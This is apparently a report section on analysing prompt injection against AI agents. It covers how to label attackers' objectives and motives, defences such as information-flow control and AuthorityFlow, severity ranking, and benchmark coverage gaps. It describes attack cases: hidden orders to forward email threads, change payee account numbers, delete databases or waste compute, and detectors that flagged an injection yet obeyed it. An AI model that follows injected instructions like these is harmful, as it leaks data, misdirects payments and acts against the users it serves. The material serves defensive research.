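Competition organisers know the objective because they set it. Only 1.4 per cent of the distinct entries in Damianakis and Psounis's copy of the email contest data succeeded, but the organisers know the objective of the failed entries too. Benchmark designers also know the objective, since they choose a goal before they write an attack.

Researchers could use such data to measure accuracy directly, by hiding the assigned task from labellers and counting how often they name it. The test might be too easy, because a contestant who needs the assistant to send an email usually has to ask for one, which nearly gives the objective away. A labeller could do very well on it and still be fooled by something like the attack on Devin, in which the first page contained only a request to run a local web server and visit a second page. Some contest entries were presumably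 also sent to find out what a defence would block, and the organisers' label would be wrong about their immediate purpose.

Analysts can usually confirm the motive for an attack found in the field only if the person responsible explains it. Bailey explained his order to print "cabbage", and the ICML organisers described the prompts they had hidden in papers. People who explain themselves are an unusual group, because protesters want an audience and conferences have to justify their decisions, while thieves have good reason to stay silent. An accuracy rate based only on explained cases would therefore be a poor measure of how well analysts recognise theft.

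### When the classifier reads the attack

A language model has to read injections to classify them, so it has the same weakness as the systems under attack. Khodayari and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models may be open to injection. In six cases in their experiment on web page summaries, a model flagged the injected instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. A classifier could also detect an attack and still give the answer the attacker asked for.

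An attacker may be able to mislead the classifier without taking control of it. If the supplier's message contained a line saying that the company's security team had sent it as a test, a model or a person might believe the line and record the objective as a test. Chang and colleagues tell their models to treat the injected text as evidence of what the attacker asks for, never as proof that its claims are true. They also restrict the output to the permitted labels and a one-sentence reason, so a hijacked classifier could mislabel a case but could not send an email.

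The quotations that Damianakis and Psounis require offer some protection, because a label without supporting text is easy to spot, but they don't help if an injection causes the model to omit a label. Where possible, replacing the attacker's request with a placeholder is a stronger precaution, since it removes the command the attacker most wants a model to obey. This doesn't work for labelling objectives, because the request is usually the best clue to the objective.

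### A record that keeps its reasons

A single label such as "data theft" doesn't show how the analyst reached it. Chang and colleagues instruct their models not to answer "unknown" or state their confidence. Their software skips a question when it lacks the necessary facts, but otherwise the model has to choose. Forcing a choice is convenient for measuring a benchmark. In an investigation, though, a colleague may have to act on the label, so the analyst should write down the evidence, the alternatives and the degree of confidence.

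Here is such a record for the supplier's message, filled in before anyone has checked the company's register of security tests. It uses the invented probabilities from the earlier calculation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's task | Summarise the message |
| Request | Forward the whole thread to an outside address |
| Construction | Instruction manipulation; the evidence is the order itself, quoted in full |
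| Delivery | Body of an email, in plain view; original message saved with its headers |
| Observed result | The log shows a call to the mail tool with the outside address |
| Evidence about the objective | Someone registered the outside domain a week ago, with a name like the supplier's; five colleagues received copies with different codes |
| Starting estimate | Theft 60%, authorised test 30%, prank 10%, from past cases and the request |
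| Current estimate | Theft 60%, authorised test 40%, prank under 1% |
| Confidence in the estimate | Low: the domain points to theft and the codes point to a test |
| What would change it | The register: a test is over 99% likely if it lists the domain, and theft is 94% likely if it doesn't |
| Motive | Blank; no evidence |
| Impact | An outsider may have the prices in the thread |
| Second analyst, working separately | Theft 27%, authorised test 73%; started from 30% and 60% |

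Analysts record their confidence separately from the estimate to show how much new evidence could change the estimate. Theft is the most likely explanation at 60 per cent, but checking the register could overturn that. If an analyst had already checked every available record and still arrived at 60 per cent, a colleague would have no reason to wait before acting.

If each analyst had to choose one label, the first would write "theft" and the second "test", and a measure such as kappa would count this as complete disagreement. The record shows that they accept the same evidence and differ only about how often the company tests its own assistant, which they can settle by looking at past tests.

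Saving an injection's original text lets later analysts relabel it even after it disappears. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked injections that had been in the HTML of web pages the previous October, and about a third were gone.

Recorded probabilities also let a team check whose estimates about attackers are more accurate, at least in cases it eventually resolves. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between an analyst's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the register lists the domain, the message was a test, and the first analyst's 60 per cent for theft scores 0.36 while the second's 27 per cent scores 0.07. One case could be luck, but averages over fifty resolved cases would show whose estimates deserve more weight.

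## Does a defender need to know the motive?

The motive is blank in the analyst's record of the supplier's message, but the company still has to stop the next message like it. Its defences could look for how an injection is built, limit what untrusted text can cause, or guard against the results an attacker might want. None of these requires the company to know why someone sent a particular message. Motive matters later, when the company decides what to do about the person who sent it.

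### Defending against the construction

Damianakis and Psounis pair each of PIAtlas's six classes with the kinds of defence that target it.

| Class | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Detect when the model drifts from the user's task; train it to rank the operator's instructions above those in documents |
| Structural spoofing | Separate outside text from instructions with delimiters, marks or distinct fields |
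| Obfuscation | Decode text before checking it; filter out encoded or improbable strings |
| Social engineering | Train the model to resist persuasion; verify claims of authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | Train the model to behave the same way in any fictional setting; limit the personas it can adopt |
| Output coercion | Check the answer with a classifier or against a fixed format; restrict who can write the opening of the model's answer |

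The main advantage of this approach is that a defender needs only the text. A defence that stops fake "System:" labels from gaining the operator's authority helps whether the attacker's aim is theft, fraud or a joke. With structural separation, for example, the developer marks everything that came from outside, so a label typed into an email remains part of the email. A team can also test its defences against each class of attack to find the weak ones.

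But attackers can make the same request with a different construction, and a defence against one class of construction may fail against another. Damianakis and Psounis note that fake control markers in a tool's output can override the ranking of roles that some models learn in training. Instruction manipulation appeared in all thirteen incidents they examined, while structural spoofing appeared in only five, or six with documented variants, so even a perfect defence against spoofing would not have affected most of the attacks.

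Some attacks barely need an instruction. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study parameter poisoning, in which the attacker keeps the agent's intended action but gets it to use a wrong value, such as a different bank account. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 93 per cent of the time against an agent running Qwen3.6-27B and 58 per cent against one running GPT-4o. With spotlighting, a method of marking untrusted text, the rates were 69 and 60 per cent respectively. Marking probably helps less here because the agent has to take some facts from outside text to do its job, and the marking doesn't show which ones.

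### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Information-flow control restricts what an agent can do after reading an injection, whatever the injection's wording. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label all the data an agent handles. Software outside the model checks those labels before the agent takes a consequential action.

The simplest integrity labels, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes, are T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. Data that combines several sources takes the more restrictive label:

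T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U.

In the supplier case, the employee's request is T and the message is U. Once the assistant reads the message, its whole context counts as U. If the company's policy allows mail to outside addresses only from a T context, the software refuses to forward the thread. It would refuse whether the attacker was a thief, a tester or a prankster, and however they worded the order.

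Confidentiality labels record who may read the data. When an agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Suppose the employee, the finance director and the supplier may read the thread, while only the employee and the finance director may read an internal price list. The assistant could then send an answer based on both to the finance director but not to the supplier. This rule would also prevent an accidental leak with no attacker involved.

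Costa and colleagues built these checks into FIDES, a planner that decides which tool an agent calls next. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so the protection depends on someone writing good policies. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a second model derives the policy from the user's request, and others in which users set the permissions themselves.

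A strict policy can also block work that the user wants. After reading one outside email, the assistant could not write to any outside address for the rest of the session, even at the employee's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that nobody can yet track labels reliably through a language model, so the system has to assume that every input influenced the output. Operators can make exceptions, for example by letting a coding agent trust a particular installation guide for a particular purpose, but each exception gives attackers a reason to tamper with the trusted document.

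FIDES needs fewer exceptions because it can store untrusted text where the planning model doesn't see it. A separate model with no tools reads the text and returns only an answer in a fixed form, such as a date. Under the same enforcement, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) try to let an agent recover after it has encountered untrusted data. Their system checks each tool call before it runs and the result before the model reads it. They report that it kept between 64 and 91 per cent utility and that they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.2 per cent could still produce that result, and attacks unlike those tested could succeed more often.

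Chang and colleagues' invoice with the false total shows one limit of these controls. The assistant takes no action beyond answering, and both the true and the false total come from the same untrusted invoice. Blocking every answer based on untrusted text would also block every summary of an outside document. To catch the error, someone has to compare the answer with the invoice or another record, such as the purchase order.

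Rules stored in memory cause a different problem. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may save an attacker's rule in one session and load it in another as trusted guidance, even though it came from an untrusted document. A control that covers only the first session would then work as designed but not prevent the attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labeling everything an agent writes to or retrieves from memory. The rule would then still count as untrusted a month later. However, a harmless preference that the agent had picked up from an email would also count as untrusted, and every session that loaded it could face the same restrictions.

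Labels also give little protection when the policy trusts the source. If an intruder takes over a colleague's mailbox and the company treats internal mail as trusted, the forwarding order is labeled T (trusted).

### Matching controls to objectives

Lu argues that exposing a system prompt, triggering a tool without permission and inflating costs are different objectives that require different mitigations. The argument is strongest for controls that prevent one result but not another. For example, a limit on outgoing data won't correct a biased recommendation, and a spending limit won't stop an assistant from sending one cheap email that contains a password.

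| Objective | Control | Example of what it stops | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Limits on where data can go | Forwarding the thread to an unknown address | A leak through an outlet that nobody listed |
| Task redirection | Checks on the values in tool calls and on answers | Paying an account number taken from an email | A false summary with no independent record to compare |
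| Resource exhaustion | Limits on spending, steps and output | An agent that keeps calling the same tool | Many small sessions that each stay under the limit |

Limits on outgoing data have to cover every outlet. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends a policy on data that passes between tools, so that text from a web-reading tool can't make an email tool send out private data. In EchoLeak, however, the data left through an image address in the chat window. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* treats the answer the user sees as another outlet with its own label, which is closer to what was needed to stop that attack.

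For redirection, Wang and colleagues propose a check called AuthorityFlow. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains a note that the supplier has changed banks.

1. Before it examines the proposed payment, AuthorityFlow decides which sources may settle which facts. The invoice might settle the amount, while only the company's own payee record may settle the account number.
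2. It traces each value in the payment back to the text that supports it. Here, the new account number comes from the note.
3. It checks whether the text supports the value and whether its source has the authority to settle that fact.

For a fact f and its evidence E, the third step is

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f),

where S means that the evidence supports the fact and Auth means that every source behind the evidence has authority over it. The payment goes ahead only if V is true for every fact it depends on. The note does support the new account number, but it has no authority to set it, so AuthorityFlow blocks the payment. It doesn't need to know whether a fraudster or a careless bookkeeper wrote the note.

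Wang and colleagues tested this on 144 tasks, each with and without an attack. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B. CaMeL plans the task from trusted input, handles untrusted data separately and enforces policies on tool calls. DRIFT also keeps untrusted text out of planning.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
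| None | 90% | 3% | 93% |
| Spotlighting | 92% | 26% | 69% |
| DRIFT | 86% | 44% | 40% |
| CaMeL | 44% | 29% | 1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 83% | 27% | 9% |
| AuthorityFlow with a repair step | 85% | 58% | 9% |

CaMeL let through one attack and AuthorityFlow let through thirteen, but CaMeL completed about half as many ordinary tasks. A bank might accept that loss, while a travel agent probably wouldn't. The comparison somewhat favours AuthorityFlow, because Wang and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark around parameter poisoning.

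In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a spending limit of $0.05 per session would have let all nine normal sessions finish and cut the median attack's cost of $0.715 by 93 per cent. But nine sessions are too few to base a real limit on, and an unusually long legitimate task could exceed it. An attacker who wants to stop the agent could also do so by triggering the limit.

A company needs these limits even if it has information-flow controls. Costa and colleagues list higher operating costs among attackers' possible goals, but a rule against consequential actions doesn't limit how long a model can spend thinking about a Sudoku puzzle that an attacker has put on a web page.

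An operator can set up all these controls before an attack, because which ones are needed depends on what the system can do. The supplier's assistant needs limits on outgoing mail because it has a mail tool. If it can pay invoices, it also needs checks on account numbers, and if it keeps memories, it needs controls on what it saves. The operator has to know which objectives are possible, but not which one the next attacker will have.

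The same is true of giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task. The lifecycle survey also recommends that sensitive tools let the user preview, confirm and undo an action. Confirmation is useful for a large payment, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of repeated requests and that attackers can trick them into agreeing.

### Ranking the severity of an attack

Companies also have to decide which injections to deal with first. Unit 42 ranks them by the attacker's apparent intent because defenders have little information about which methods succeed. Its four severity levels describe the harm an injection could do if it worked. Low-severity attacks would waste effort or spoil an answer, medium ones would bias decisions such as hiring, high ones would involve money or scams, and critical ones would threaten systems or large amounts of data.

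This is a reasonable way to rank pages on the public web, where Unit 42 can read the injection but usually can't see which AI systems visit. A company knows much more about its own systems. It could estimate the expected harm as

expected harm = Σ P(system i obeys) × harm system i can do,

adding up every system i that reads the text.

Unit 42 rates the hidden comment that tells AI systems to delete their database as critical. For a crawler with no access to a database, the expected harm from deletion is zero. If an agent can delete a database that would cost $100,000 to restore, and there is a 1.6 per cent chance that it obeys, the expected harm is $1,600. The 1.6 per cent is the rate at which models followed injected text in Khodayari and colleagues' web tests. An agent that can delete databases may be more or less likely to obey than a model writing summaries, so a company would have to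 test its own agent.

| Injection | Unit 42's level | A system with little access | A system with broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete your database | Critical | No deletion | Loss of the database |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | High | No payment | Loss of $5,000 |
| Write only positive reviews of a spa | Medium | One biased answer | Biased recommendations to many users |
| Print "cabbage" five million times | Low | A few cents, with a cap on output | Repeated charges, if the agent keeps trying |

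Ranking by access can therefore reverse Unit 42's order. A company whose assistant reads thousands of pages a day but can't reach a database has more to lose from the "cabbage" prompt than from the deletion command. Access is also easier to determine than intent, since the company can look up which tools its assistant has.

Ranking by realised harm means the company no longer has to estimate whether the system obeyed. It is the right way to decide whose data to recover or which payments to reverse. But it comes too late for prevention and makes near misses look trivial. The Amazon Q prompt reached developers' machines with instructions to delete their files, but did no reported damage to customers because of a syntax error. A team that ranked incidents only by damage might have left the build system unfixed.

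Unit 42's levels are useful as a first guess about an unfamiliar page. A company should then adjust them for what its own systems can access, and record any actual harm separately. The author's playfulness or anger shouldn't change the rating unless it affects what is likely to happen next.

### What classification changes in testing

A company choosing a defence will probably look at its benchmark score, which covers only the attacks in that benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis defined six construction classes and counted a class as covered only if at least 5 per cent of a benchmark's templates use it. Among four agent benchmarks often used to evaluate defences, ASB and InjecAgent cover two classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of the four has a template that uses scenario framing. Only two sources in the comparison cover all six classes with genuine injections, and both are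 small, with 154 and 20 templates.

A text filter that does well on ASB has therefore been tested against direct commands and fake formatting, but not against social engineering or obfuscation. This gap matters less for information-flow control, which works the same way whatever the wording. For that defence, it matters more whether the benchmark includes attacks that change a value inside an authorised action or plant a rule for a later session.

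Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions cover such differences. The dimensions form 36 pairs, and each dimension has two labels, so there are four combinations of labels per pair and 144 overall. Nine benchmarks together had no examples of 19 of these combinations (13.2 per cent). Most of the missing combinations paired two of the less common labels, such as hidden, conditional, split across several texts, or designed to change the agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations of two such labels, 15 were missing. One example was enough to count a combination as covered, so probably far fewer than the remaining 125 were covered thoroughly.

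To find out whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues had a model write a variant of each of 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks. Each variant had to be conditional, concern the same topic as the user's task, and change only the content of an authorised action or answer. Their labelling software accepted 35 variants on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

None of the 40 original attacks worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, even without an added defence, but seven of the variants did. The next table shows the results for the variants on Luna and on an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. MELON looks for injections by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove them, and the DeBERTa detector is a small text classifier.

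| Defence | Successful attacks on Luna, of 40 | Successful attacks on Llama, of 40 | User tasks Llama completed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| MELON | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| CaMeL | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The defences looked equally secure on Luna against the original attacks, but the variants exposed differences, including a possible weakness in MELON. MELON's comparison relies on a test that hides the user's request, and a conditional attack triggered by that request stays dormant during such a test. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector each let three attacks through on Luna, but the agent completed 36 of the 40 user tasks with PromptArmor and only 16 with DeBERTa. It completed 11 with CaMeL, and an agent that abandons most of its work may also give attackers fewer chances to succeed.

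These numbers are small, and each configuration ran only once per case, so the difference between seven and eight is not meaningful. Some variants also changed the user's task or the attacker's objective as well as the intended properties. In one published example, an order to email out every file became a request to add a contact address to the answer, which an agent may see less reason to refuse. The experiment shows that the original 40 attacks were a poor test of these defences, but it does not show which of the three properties caused the new failures.

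Neither group of researchers needed to know an attacker's motive to find these gaps. A conditional instruction to change an account number tests the same defence whether a thief or a student wrote it.

### Where motive still matters

Whoever was responsible, the company that received the supplier's message should block the outside address, save the logs and check what the assistant sent. Its later steps depend more on the attacker.

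Motive can help predict whether the attacker will come back. Someone paid to obtain the company's prices has a reason to try again with different wording, or to approach an employee directly if the assistant stops working. An authorised tester will stop when the test ends, while a protester may continue until the company responds publicly. These are only expectations, and a thief may move on to an easier target. They could still justify watching the finance department's mail for a month after an attempted theft, though that would be excessive after a joke.

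Motive also affects how the company treats a security researcher. The company can't identify a researcher from the text of the attack alone, so it has to look at what else the sender did. A researcher might use a test account, take no more data than necessary and report the flaw promptly. A criminal can imitate some of this, especially after getting caught. The company should therefore check a claim of research against access logs and messages from before it discovered the attack, and should not restore anyone's access just because the explanation sounds plausible.

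Decisions about disclosure depend partly on the motive. If a researcher found the flaw and nobody else seems to know about it, the company and the researcher can agree to publish after a fix, as happened with EchoLeak. If a criminal is already using it, waiting leaves other companies exposed, and they may need a warning before the fix is ready. People whose data has leaked have a separate interest in knowing. The company should decide whether to tell them based mainly on what left its systems and who can now read it, since even a well-meaning recipient may store the data carelessly.

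The law distinguishes intent from motive. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. A prosecutor would have to prove that intent and knowledge, but not a motive such as greed or spite. Someone who sent the supplier's message to embarrass the company could have the same intent to obtain the thread as someone who meant to sell it. An entry in the register of security tests would matter a great deal, because it bears on whether the access was authorised.

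The attacker's further plans can matter too. Section 2 makes unauthorised access a more serious offence when the person intends to commit certain other crimes, such as fraud. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by people who intend to impair a computer or hinder access to data, or who are reckless about doing so. Someone who plants a destructive prompt expecting it to fail might therefore still commit an offence. It is less certain how courts will apply these sections to text that a model follows than to an ordinary break-in.

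The analyst's 60 per cent estimate of theft is enough to justify blocking an address and checking the register, but it would be far too weak to prove intent in a criminal trial.
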